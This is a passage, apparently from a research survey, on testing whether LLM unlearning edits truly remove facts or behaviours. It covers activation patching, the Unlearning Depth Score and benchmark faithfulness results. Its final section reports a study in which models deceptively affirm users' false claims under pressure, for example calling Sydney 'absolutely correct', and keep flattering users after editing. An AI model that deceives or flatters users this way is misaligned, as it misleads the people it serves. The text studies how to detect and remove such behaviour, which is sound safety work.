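Sharma and Trivedi restored the weights of whole layers. The RMU edit had changed only layers 6, 7 and 8 of Zephyr. Restoring layer 6 alone raised accuracy to 63%, and restoring layer 7 alone raised it to 62%. If the answers had been stored only in layer 6, restoring layer 7 could not have brought them back, so most of the knowledge was probably elsewhere in the model.

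In the opposite direction, putting any one of the edited layers into the original model left its accuracy at 64% to 66%, and only putting in all three lowered it to 30%. A researcher who had tested the layers one at a time in the original model would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee et al., May 2026) combines two directions of patching into a single number, the Unlearning Depth Score. The score ranges from 0 for a fully intact fact to 1 for a fact erased to the level of a reference model. The original model receives the activations in every run because it knows the facts and can decode them.

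The calculation starts with the words that state the fact in the correct answer, such as "historical fiction" in an answer that ends "in the genre of historical fiction". The researchers give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token in those words given the correct tokens before it.

They then replace the original model's residual stream at layer ℓ with the reference model's, at the positions where the model predicts those tokens. The average drop in log-probability shows how much the original model knows at that layer that the reference model doesn't:

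D_ref(ℓ) = average of [log P(token, original) − log P(token, original with reference activations)]

Layers where this drop is 0.05 or less don't count, because they carry too little of the fact to measure. At the remaining layers, the researchers repeat the patch with the edited model's activations:

D_edit(ℓ) = average of [log P(token, original) − log P(token, original with edited activations)]

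If the edit erased the fact, the edited model's activations should cause as large a drop as the reference model's. If the fact is intact, they should cause almost none. Dividing one drop by the other gives the share erased at each layer, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1:

erased(ℓ) = D_edit(ℓ) / D_ref(ℓ)

The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers that count, so layers that carry more of the fact contribute more:

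score = sum of [D_ref(ℓ) × erased(ℓ)] / sum of D_ref(ℓ)

A model's score is the average over all the facts. To check the scale, Lee and colleagues scored models trained without part of the forget set. A small Llama model scored 0.15 when trained without 10% of the set and 0.50 when trained without 50%. For a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.10 and 0.46.

### A fact that the logit lens missed

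Lee and colleagues give the layer-by-layer figures for one fact, that an invented author writes historical fiction. The edited model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The table compares patching with a version of the logit lens that reads all three models' activations through the original model's output matrix:

| Layer | Patching, D_ref | Patching, D_edit | Patching, erased | Lens, D_ref | Lens, D_edit | Lens, erased |
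|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | — | — | — | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |
| Published score | | | 0.209 | | | 0.801 |

At layer 13, patching the reference model's activations into the original model reduces the probability of each answer token to about 27% of its usual value (e^−1.299), while patching in the edited model's activations reduces it only to about 74%. The original model can therefore still recover most of the fact from the edited model's activations.

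To check the patching score, we can multiply each D_ref by the share erased and add up the results:

0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436 = 0.862

The D_ref values add up to 4.249, so the score is 0.862 / 4.249 ≈ 0.203. The published figure of 0.209 also includes layers that the printed table omits. The same calculation for the lens gives about 0.76, compared with the published 0.801.

The lens failed because it applies a fixed output matrix. The edit seems to have changed how the middle layers represent the fact, so the matrix no longer matched it. Patching passes the same activations through the original model's remaining layers, which can convert them back into a usable form. Layer 15 is the last layer, so no layers remain to convert the activations, and the two methods give identical figures.

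In the lens figures, the answer looks even less probable at layer 13 of the edited model than at the same layer of the reference model, which never learned the fact. If the fact were simply missing from the edited model, the answer should look about equally probable in both. The score hides this difference because it sets every ratio above 1 to exactly 1, so a developer should also check the uncapped ratios.

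A better output test might have found this fact without any patching. Applying the original output matrix to the edited model's final vector still gives each answer token about 65% of its usual probability. The edited model's own output matrix is probably very similar, so if someone supplied the opening of the answer, up to "in the genre of", the model would probably still favor "historical fiction". Yoon and colleagues similarly found that forgotten names came back when they supplied the opening words.

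### Models trained to say "I don't know"

Lee and colleagues also scored a model trained directly to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. Its overall score was only 0.076, but one type of question stood out:

| Type of answer | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
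| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

One suggested explanation is that "I don't know" works as a negation of a yes-or-no answer but is unrelated in meaning to a name or a book title. The training may therefore change deeper layers for yes-or-no questions.

The position of the answer may be a simpler explanation. In the researchers' yes-or-no example, "Yes" is the first word, so the score measures the position where the training taught the model to write "I" instead. In their other examples, the measured words follow a supplied opening such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past the point where it would have declined. A researcher could separate the two explanations by rewording the yes-or-no answers so that "yes" comes later in the sentence. If the score fell to the level of the other types, position would be the cause.

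### A patching test for refusal

A similar test could show whether an edit removed refusals or only suppressed them. What follows is a proposal, not an established method. The developer would choose harmless medical questions that the original assistant refuses and a reference assistant answers, and would use the refusal log-odds R in place of the answer's log-probability:

D_ref(ℓ) = R(original) − R(original with reference activations at layer ℓ)

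D_edit(ℓ) = R(original) − R(original with edited activations at layer ℓ)

The developer would patch every position from the end of the question to the end of the prompt, since Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal appears after the formatting tokens. The rest of the calculation stays the same. In this invented example, one edit suppresses refusals in the last few layers and the other removes the signal for them:

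| Layer | D_ref | D_edit, suppressing edit | D_edit, removing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 32 (last) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Score | | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Score without the last layer | | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The suppressing edit scores 0.49 almost entirely because of the last layer. Patching that layer reproduces the edited model's output, which no longer refuses, so any edit that stops refusals in the output scores close to 1 there. The developer should therefore report each layer's score separately. Scores that stay near 0 for many layers and then jump near the end would suggest suppression.

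Copying the original model's activations into the edited one is less useful here. The assistant must still refuse to help a poisoner, so its later layers should still turn a refusal signal into a refusal. If the patch makes it refuse, that isn't evidence that the edit failed. The developer should also run the main test on requests from poisoners, for which D_edit should stay near 0.

Sharma and Trivedi ran something close to the baseline half of this test. They took a Llama 2 chat model that other researchers had trained to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt (the original, in the terms used here) and copied in activations from a clean version of the model (the reference). Over 200 prompts, the unwanted refusals declined gradually as the researchers patched deeper layers, and almost disappeared only past about 70% of the model's depth. This shows that patching can reveal where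 an unwanted refusal depends on a model's activations, but the experiment included no edited model, so it doesn't show whether the full test would work.

### What the original model can read

A low depth score means that the original model can decode the fact from the edited model's activations, but the edited model may not use them that way. In the toy model, patching the signal r from the model with edit A into the original model still makes the original refuse, even though the edited model cancels r's effect and answers.

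Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If the receiving model already stores the fact, it might supply the fact itself, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the copied activations contained it. The Unlearning Depth Score is open to this objection because its receiver is always the original model. It also patches only the positions that predict the answer, so later layers can still use the original model's own vectors for the question.

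Comparison with the reference model addresses much of the objection. If the original model could supply the fact regardless of what it received, the reference model's activations would cause no drop either, and the layer wouldn't count. But the edited model may have kept something the reference model never had, such as a strong representation of which invented author the question is about. The original model might use that representation to retrieve the author's genre from its own weights. The score would then be low even though the edited model had lost the genre.

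To test for this, a developer could copy the edited model's activations into the reference model, which has no genre to look up. If the correct answer becomes much more probable in layers well before the output, the activations must contain it. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the reference model may be unable to use the fact in the form the edited model stores it.

A high score can also be misleading. The RMU edit to Zephyr left the layers above layer 8 unchanged. Copying the edited model's activations into the original at layer 8, at every position, would therefore reproduce the edited model's answers exactly, and the knowledge would seem to be gone. But Sharma and Trivedi found that much of it was still there. They computed a single direction from the edited model's activations and removed it at one layer, which raised accuracy from 31% to 49%. A random vector of the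 same size had almost no effect. Nothing came from the original model, so the extra correct answers must have come from the edited model's weights.

Patching into the original model is best at exposing edits that act late, after the model has formed the answer. It can miss an edit that disrupts early layers but leaves the knowledge stored in later ones. A score near 0 is good evidence of suppression if the check with the reference model agrees, but a score near 1 still needs support from a relearning test.

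### Scoring without a reference model

The developer of the medical assistant may not have a reference model. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring only D_edit and averaging it over all layers and facts. On 150 edited models, this average gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994.

This is enough to choose between two edits of the same model, but not to support a claim of removal. An average drop of 0.4 could correspond to nearly all of the original model's knowledge or only a small part of it, and D_ref is needed to tell which. All 150 models also came from one small Llama model and one benchmark, TOFU.

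A developer might use the model from before assistant training as a substitute. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the refusal direction differs between models before and after this training and transfers poorly between them. Some of the drop in D_ref could then come from a mismatch in how the two models represent refusal, instead of a missing refusal signal. That would make D_ref too large and the share erased too small, so a successful edit could look like suppression.

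### Short answers and damaged activations

The depth score requires a short answer in which the words that carry the fact can be located. Lee and colleagues used a language model to mark those words in each TOFU answer, and 6 of the 400 questions had no layer with a large enough drop to score. Lee and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to long answers or reasoning in several steps. Refusals can be located at the start of the answer, but a test based on a few opening tokens would still miss a refusal such as "That is a question for your doctor".

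Refusal log-odds can also fall because the patch broke the model. When Sharma and Trivedi copied in activations from unrelated text in their refusal experiments, at least 93% of the answers were gibberish. Gibberish rarely begins with "Sorry", so the proposed test could count it as a completely erased refusal. Adding random noise as large as the normal difference between the two models left refusals almost unchanged, which suggests the content of the activations matters more than the size of the change. The developer should generate full answers from the patched model and record the logits of refusal and compliance tokens separately, because damage is a likely cause if both fall.

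Less obvious damage can occur when the receiving model gets activations unlike any it normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such activations to be common across many methods of intervention. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for them by learning the normal range of each component's activations and flagging patched ones that fall more than about two standard deviations outside it. Flagged activations are most suspicious when they account for at least a tenth of the difference the researcher is trying to explain.

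Another useful control would be a copy of the original assistant trained on unrelated text for as long as the edit took. It should still refuse the medical questions. If its activations also cause a large drop in the original model, the test is partly measuring ordinary changes from training.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measurement can also change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Refusal log-odds avoid most of this distortion.

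Patching a single attention head is also risky because other heads can compensate for the change. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, the other heads made up about 70% of the lost effect. Replacing the whole residual stream at a layer leaves fewer components that can compensate, but later layers can still recover information from any positions the developer didn't patch.

Finally, as with output tests, a patching result applies only to prompts like those in the test.

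## How the tests score when the right answer is known

Different tests can give conflicting results for the same edit, as the logit lens and activation patching did when used to check whether an edit had erased an invented author's genre. Studying that edited model further won't show which test to trust, because nobody knows independently whether the fact is still there. Researchers therefore try the tests on models whose training they controlled, where they know the right answer.

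### Models with a known history

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 60 models for this purpose. All were versions of Llama-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and the facts were about TOFU's 200 invented authors. Half the models learned the facts about 20 of the authors and half did not. To stop a test from succeeding by picking up the format of the training text, the researchers used three kinds of training data for each group:

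| Models that learned the facts | Models that did not |
|---|---|
| All the original questions and answers | Only the questions about the other 180 authors |
| The answers about the 20 authors reworded | The questions about the 20 authors paired with wrong answers |
| The facts about the 20 authors written as biographies | Biographies of real celebrities instead |

The models trained on wrong answers are a particularly useful control because their training included the questions. A score that detects only familiarity with the questions would wrongly indicate knowledge of the facts in these models. For each kind of data, the researchers used five learning rates and saved the model at two points in training, giving 30 models per group.

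They call a test faithful if it gives higher knowledge scores to the models that learned the facts:

faithfulness = share of all 900 pairs (one model from each group) in which the model that learned the facts scores higher

A faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Lee and colleagues used the same design in May 2026 to compare 20 scores, including their own Unlearning Depth Score. They also made 150 edited models with eight unlearning methods to test whether each score stays stable when the model changes slightly.

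### Benchmark scores built on token probabilities

The simplest of the 20 scores is the answer probability. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens, so longer answers don't automatically score lower:

answer probability = e^(average log-probability per token)

The truth ratio compares the correct answer with a wrong one of similar form:

truth ratio = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong)]

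Here each P is an answer probability as defined above. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, so the truth ratio is 0.75. If an edit makes the model less likely to write any answer of this kind, both probabilities might fall to a hundredth of what they were. The correct answer's probability is then 0.006, which looks like removal, but the truth ratio is still 0.75. A model that had never learned the fact should give the two answers about equal probability and score about 0.5, so a score far below 0.5 would be suspicious too.

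Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens supplied / tokens in the answer)

If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. The tester supplies the beginning, so this score can reveal an edit that mainly changes how answers begin, like the one Yoon and colleagues found.

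Membership inference tries to detect whether a particular text was in the training data. One common version starts from the model's average loss on an answer:

loss = −(average log-probability per token)

The researchers calculate the loss for answers in the forget set and for similar answers that were never in the training data. For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues generated new invented authors to provide the second set. The membership score is the share of pairs in which the forget-set answer has the lower loss. It should be about 0.5 for a model that saw neither set, but the two sets are never perfectly matched, so evaluators often measure how close the edited model comes to a reference model:

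closeness = 1 − |edited score − reference score| / reference score

*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that membership scores detect exact training texts and can't be expected to detect related knowledge. They are better suited to checking whether a patient's record was deleted than whether a model has lost a dangerous skill.

### Which scores separate the two groups

Lee and colleagues found large differences in faithfulness:

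| Score | What it uses | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (Unlearning Depth Score) | Internal activations | 0.971 |
| Truth ratio | Output probabilities | 0.947 |
| Logit lens | Internal activations | 0.927 |
| Membership inference (loss) | Output probabilities | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | Written continuations | 0.891 |
| Answer probability | Output probabilities | 0.816 |
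| Fisher information | Sensitivity to changes in the weights | 0.712 |
| Representation similarity | Internal activations | 0.648 |

The truth ratio nearly matches patching, although it needs no access to the model's activations. The gap of 0.024 amounts to about 22 of the 900 pairs. With 30 models in each group, the standard error of a figure near 0.95 is about 0.03, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

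Tests that look inside a model aren't always better either. Representation similarity, which compares how two models arrange the same examples in relation to one another, and Fisher information both did much worse than plain answer probability. Lee and colleagues explain that the arrangement can change without a loss of knowledge. In these 60 models, the learning rate and the format of the training text probably also changed it.

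The three best scores all measure support for a particular answer relative to a baseline. The truth ratio compares it with support for a wrong answer, while patching and the logit lens compare it with a reference model. Answer probability has no baseline, and representation similarity isn't tied to a particular answer. These differences may explain much of the ranking.

Dorna and colleagues had reported similar figures for the truth ratio (0.95), extraction strength (0.92) and answer probability (0.82). This agreement suggests that the calculations are correct, but it isn't an independent replication because both studies used the same model and benchmark.

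A more serious limitation is that nobody had edited any of the 60 models. Faithfulness measures whether a score separates models that learned some facts from models that never did, and neither kind was trained to hide anything. A score could do this perfectly and still fail on every edit that suppresses knowledge. Edited models appear only in the stability tests, where the researchers don't know in advance which edits succeeded.

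### Stability under compression and retraining

For each score, Dorna and colleagues selected edited models that had kept at least 80% of their general usefulness and that the score classified as having forgotten the facts. They then changed these models in two ways. Compressing the weights to 4 bits adds no information about the authors, so if the knowledge score rises afterward, the original classification was probably wrong. One pass of training on the forget set does add information, so they compared the rise with the rise in a reference model given the same training:

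compression stability = before / after, capped at 1

relearning stability = rise in the reference model / rise in the edited model, capped at 1

Lee and colleagues objected that these formulas penalize only rises. Compression can also make a model write worse, which lowers some scores without removing any knowledge. They therefore penalized changes in both directions:

compression stability = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

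relearning stability = 1 − |edited change − reference change| / (|edited change| + |reference change|)

If compression doubles a knowledge score from 0.2 to 0.4, the old formula gives 0.5 and the new one gives 0.67. If the score instead falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the old formula gives 1 and the new one still gives 0.67. The new formula is therefore stricter about falls but more lenient about rises. A rise is the more worrying error for someone checking a claim of removal, so the new formula isn't clearly an improvement.

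The table shows both sets of results, with the old formulas in the 2025 columns and the new ones in the 2026 columns:

| Score | Compression, 2025 | Compression, 2026 | Relearning, 2025 | Relearning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | — | 0.968 | — | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | — | 0.959 | — | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength | 0.95 | 0.970 | 0.68 | 0.770 |
| Answer probability | 0.60 | 0.924 | 0.70 | 0.642 |
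| Membership inference (loss) | 0.48 | 0.935 | 0.57 | 0.519 |
| Truth ratio | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.43 | 0.234 |
| Representation similarity | — | 0.997 | — | 0.013 |

The truth ratio separated the two groups very well, but its stability score under relearning is only 0.234. In an edited model with exactly that score, the truth ratio could have risen about 7.5 times as much as in the reference model. The truth ratio probably did usually rise more in the edited models, because the older formula, which penalizes only that case, also gave a low score.

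The truth ratio may be accurate despite the low figure. If a model prefers a wrong answer before training and the correct one after only about 13 steps, the truth ratio measured its preferences accurately both times. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the first reading as a measure of what the weights still contain.

As Dorna and colleagues note, a score that always gave the same number would be perfectly stable but useless. The figures also depend on which models the researchers tested. For compression, Dorna and colleagues used only models edited at a low learning rate, whose small weight changes are the easiest to undo, while the 150 models in the later study include many edited at higher rates. This may be part of the reason answer probability improved from 0.60 to 0.924. The researchers also test each score only on the models it classifies as having forgotten, so the set of models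 differs between scores.

The evidence doesn't support Lee and colleagues' suggestion that evaluators could use the depth score to avoid repeating their tests after compression and retraining. They think the score is stable because brief training quickly restores a model's written answers without much changing the deeper knowledge that patching measures. If so, the behavior can return while the depth score barely moves. A developer who is worried about retraining still has to retrain the model and read its answers.

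### A different ranking from another team

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes pictures as well as text. They trained versions with and without the facts from profiles in the MLLMU benchmark, then tested 13 scores. They did not test patching, so its 0.971 still comes only from the team that invented the score.

Their faithfulness figures reverse part of the earlier ranking:

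| Score | Llama-3.2 1B on TOFU | LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE) | 0.722 | 0.870 |

Here plain answer probability did better than the truth ratio. The quality of the wrong answers may be one reason, since another language model wrote them and the researchers checked them only automatically. If a wrong answer is clumsy or obviously implausible, even a model that never learned the fact will give the correct one a higher probability.

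The most faithful score, at 0.991, measures the largest gap between the distribution of a model's truth ratios and that of a reference model. The broader finding from TOFU therefore holds, since an output measure with a good comparison can come close to perfect separation. But the best comparison may differ between benchmarks.

The truth ratio's relearning stability was 0.992, compared with the 0.43 that Dorna and colleagues found with essentially the same formula. One possible reason is that the original LLaVA model had little to relearn. In a related experiment on MLLMU, it correctly completed 13.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions about the people to be forgotten, and the reference model completed 12.5%. Yet the original gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.499, compared with 0.254 for the reference. Training had clearly changed the probabilities but had little effect on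 the answers, which is consistent with the fill-in-the-blank score's low faithfulness of 0.626.

The stability figures for compression aren't comparable between the studies, because Chen and colleagues calculate them from a forgetting score instead of a knowledge score. If knowledge rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the older formula gives 0.67. The same change lowers forgetting from 0.90 to 0.85, and dividing 0.85 by 0.90 gives 0.94.

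Chen and colleagues ranked BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a written answer shares with the correct one, first overall. Dorna and colleagues ranked extraction strength first, and in the 2026 comparison it was the best of the scores that use only outputs. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) had also recommended it after testing five scores on Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. Extraction strength therefore has the broadest support among scores that don't require access to a model's activations, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

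### What patching changed in the ranking of methods

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the depth score would change which unlearning method looks best. They rated each method by the harmonic mean of three scores, for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The privacy score originally combined four versions of membership closeness, and they then added the depth score to it:

| Unlearning method | Rank without patching | Rank with patching | Membership closeness | Depth score |
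|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 1 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.816 |
| NPO | 2 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 3 | 2 | 0.816 | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | 4 | 4 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 5 | 0.789 | 0.515 |
| RMU | 6 | 6 | 0.711 | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | 7 | 7 | 0.091 | 0.871 |
| IdkNLL | 8 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

Only NPO and SimNPO swapped places. The other methods kept their ranks partly because a harmonic mean depends heavily on its lowest component. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions with the correct token's logit lowered, had the highest depth score but stayed in seventh place because its membership closeness was so low.

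A ranking also can't show whether any of the methods succeeded. In the faithfulness test, a depth score of 0.77 best separated the models that had learned the facts from those that hadn't, and Lee and colleagues propose it as the threshold for calling a fact erased. Only two of the eight edits scored above it, UNDIAL and AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers. The other six fell short, including NPO, whose membership closeness was 0.875. Patching therefore matters more for judging a claim of removal than the single swap suggests, although the threshold comes from unedited models.

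Other choices in the evaluation changed the ranking more than patching did. Dorna and colleagues had compared the same eight methods on the same benchmark, also with a 1B Llama model. They ranked SimNPO first and UNDIAL third, with AltPO far behind. They had chosen each method's settings without considering privacy, because measuring it requires a reference model that a developer often lacks. When they also left privacy out of the final score, gradient difference rose from last place to first. Its forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the reference model, so it scored well by making the model far worse on these questions than one that had never seen the answers.

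Changing the learning rate can also reverse a comparison. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared RMU with KL minimization on LLaVA-1.5-7B. RMU was clearly better at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL minimization was clearly better at 0.00005.

### Invented facts and a single original model

The 20-score comparison used only one small model and facts about invented authors that it had learned through extra training. Deeb and Roger's results suggested that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from initial training, and Chew and colleagues found further evidence of this. They applied NPO to two vision-language models, using real faces and landmarks that the models already knew and invented ones added through extra training. Performance on the invented faces and landmarks dropped sharply within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge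 of the real ones faded much more slowly.

They also give a theoretical reason. If a model learned a fact through extra training, restoring the weights from before that training removes the fact without harming the model's earlier abilities. No such earlier version exists for knowledge from initial training, and under the assumptions of their proof, removing it always damages something else.

These results are about unlearning methods, but they also make it uncertain how widely the ranking of tests applies. If knowledge from initial training is more entangled with the rest of the model, it may be harder to isolate with patching or to compare with a single wrong answer. Nobody has repeated the 20-score comparison on WMDP's hazardous knowledge. Doing so would require a reference model trained without that knowledge.

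Even within TOFU, results can depend on chance differences between training runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) therefore trains several original models with the same recipe instead of using only the one that comes with OpenUnlearning.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also checks outputs, by measuring the probabilities that other models assign to a reference model's answers to the questions. Reference models trained with different random seeds assigned these answers similar probabilities, but the edited models assigned them much lower ones. Most of the unlearning methods still improved greatly on TOFU's own measure of forgetting, which compares only truth ratios. An edited model can therefore resemble a reference model in how probable it makes right answers relative to wrong ones, yet differ from it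 in most of what it would write.

### Probes, refusals and edits with known results

None of these rankings includes a trained linear probe. Dorna and colleagues tried a similar test, training a new output matrix to read an intermediate layer, but dropped it because nearly every metric had a stability of about 1 under it. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes. On a scale where 1 means that nothing about the facts is readable, the original model scored 0.993 at layer 16 and the reference model 0.984. The probes failed to find the facts even in the model that had learned them, so the same failure on an edited model would not have shown that the facts were gone.

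The comparisons also cover only facts, not dispositions such as refusal. The closest equivalent of the truth ratio for refusal would be:

P(refusal tokens) / [P(refusal tokens) + P(compliance tokens)]

This is Weng and colleagues' refusal evidence expressed as a probability. In the invented example where the assistant started answering "That is a question for your doctor", the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.02 even though the assistant still refuses. An evaluator can write down the correct answer to a factual question in advance, but a refusal can take many forms. The truth ratio's good results on TOFU are therefore weak evidence of how well such a ratio would detect refusals.

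A comparison for refusal would need assistants that had learned to refuse harmless medical questions and others that had never learned to. It would also need edited models with a known result, which the studies of facts lack. Researchers could create some by adding a term to a late layer to cancel the refusal signal, as edit A does in the toy model. A test would fail if it classified those models as free of the refusal mechanism.

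Models from which a behavior is known to be gone are harder to make. *LACUNA* (2026) comes close for personal details such as email addresses. It uses a known set of target weights and measures how precisely an unlearning method changes those weights without changing others. If the details are stored only in those weights, erasing the weights directly would remove the details from the model, and researchers could then check which tests detect the removal.

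## A full audit of one removed behavior

The best available evidence on whether a disposition was removed comes from running several tests on the same edit. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) did this for one form of deception, affirming users' false beliefs under pressure. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-Distill), to stop doing this. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer.

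### Deception as a change between two contexts

One of the test questions asks which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942. Given only the question, R1-Distill correctly answers Darwin. In the pressured version, a system prompt (instructions a model's operator places before the conversation) sets the model's most important objective as keeping the user happy by agreeing, and the user suggests Sydney. R1-Distill then responds that Sydney is absolutely correct.

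Tang and Khanna call a statement deceptive if the model asserts something that it doesn't itself hold true. They take this convention from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, who test models under pressure to lie in order to separate dishonesty from plain inaccuracy. What a model holds true is, in practice, what it answers in the neutral context. The aim of the edit is therefore a match between two contexts:

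edited model's answers under pressure = original model's answers without pressure

No single string's probability can measure this kind of deception. "The answer is Sydney" is deceptive only if the same model would say Darwin when nobody is pressing it. If it would still say Sydney, the answer is an honest mistake. The word "Sydney" also appears in honest replies that correct the user, and the false claim is different for every question.

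*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) takes a simpler approach and measures the removal of sycophancy by the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of sycophantic replies. A drop in that probability doesn't show what the model writes instead, or whether its answer still depends on what the user believes.

To build the forget set, Tang and Khanna ran each original model on neutral and pressured versions of thousands of trivia questions. They kept the pairs in which the model answered the neutral version correctly but affirmed the false claim in the pressured one. They added prompts from MASK, in which the model plays a role, such as a company spokesperson, with a reason to deny a fact. This gave 2,760 pairs for QwQ and 1,359 for R1-Distill, most of them about sycophancy.

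They then compared several ways of training on these pairs. NPO, which treats unwanted answers as bad examples, lowers the probability of the deceptive answer. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to reproduce, under pressure, the reasoning and answer it originally gave without pressure. Their own method, PACT, uses the same answers but starts the reasoning with a short passage that mentions the pressure and declines to follow it. PACT also trains on a retain set of the original model's responses to harmless system prompts.

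### What the string matcher missed

The researchers sampled three answers to each held-out question, using 286 questions for QwQ and 120 for R1-Distill. A string matcher flagged a question if any of the three answers asserted the user's false claim. Claude then judged the flagged answers and rejected those that only mentioned the claim or that repeated something the model also said in the neutral context.

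| | QwQ, flagged | QwQ, judged deceptive | R1-Distill, flagged | R1-Distill, judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.0% | 66.6% | 65.0% | 50.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 2.5% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 1.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| PACT | 2.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

Each of PACT's two judged rates comes from three questions. The 95% intervals are 0.4% to 3.0% for QwQ and 0.9% to 7.1% for R1-Distill.

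The matcher also missed deception. The judge found that the original models had given in on 25 of 60 unflagged questions. If that share holds for each model, the original rates were closer to 78% and 65%. The judge found no missed cases among 50 unflagged questions after counterfactual distillation, but Tang and Khanna report no such check for PACT.

Comparing accuracy with and without pressure partly fills this gap. When the judge scored each answer by its final conclusion, PACT's accuracy on QwQ was 73.1% under pressure and 73.4% without it, and on R1-Distill it was 49.2% in both contexts. If the matcher had missed many cases of giving in, accuracy should have been clearly lower under pressure.

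These results are good evidence that the behavior has almost disappeared on the kind of prompt tested. But they rest on an automated judge whose verdicts on deception nobody has compared with human ones. A stricter rule, which uses the original model's neutral answers to define what the edited model believes, raises PACT's rates only to 1.4% and 3.3%.

### An improbable answer and a flattering tone

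On QwQ, NPO's judged rate of 2.5% is nearly as good as PACT's, but its answers differ from PACT's. In 20 of the 25 flagged answers that the judge examined, the model no longer made the false assertion but still flattered the user. In one, it told the user that their intuition was "so close to the truth".

NPO's training loss helps to explain this:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−βr)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), β controls how soon the loss levels off, and r is the log-probability of the deceptive answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original model. With Tang and Khanna's setting of β, the loss falls almost to zero once the answer's tokens are, on average, about 15% less probable than before. Over an answer of about 500 tokens, that makes the exact wording more than 10^34 times less probable, although a slightly reworded version may be almost as likely as before.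 Training reached this stage within the first 50 of its 500 steps.

Such a fall can mean little. After R1-Distill received the same treatment, the judge still found deception on a quarter of the questions. In a separate reading of one answer to each of 40 questions, the NPO model reached the right conclusion on 11, compared with 18 for the original model and 29 for the model trained with counterfactual distillation.

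The same reading is more favorable to NPO on QwQ. There, 31 of the 40 answers reached the right conclusion, compared with 35 after counterfactual distillation, so what remained of the behavior was mostly tone. The matcher had scored this model's accuracy under pressure at only 22.4%, probably because flattering answers tend to repeat the user's claim.

Strengthening NPO isn't a reliable fix. A stronger setting lowered judged deception on R1-Distill to 1.7%, but it did so because the model wrote fluent text that didn't answer the questions, and accuracy under pressure was 5%. Reports of a near-zero deception rate should therefore include accuracy.

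### Prompts unlike the training examples

The edit also has to work on new kinds of prompts. Tang and Khanna tested this with counterfactual distillation rather than PACT, reasoning that both methods train toward the same answers.

| Test | QwQ, original | QwQ, edited | R1-Distill, original | R1-Distill, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer, no system prompt | 8.8% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 3.9% |
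| Three turns of pushback from the user | 76.6% | 3.0% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
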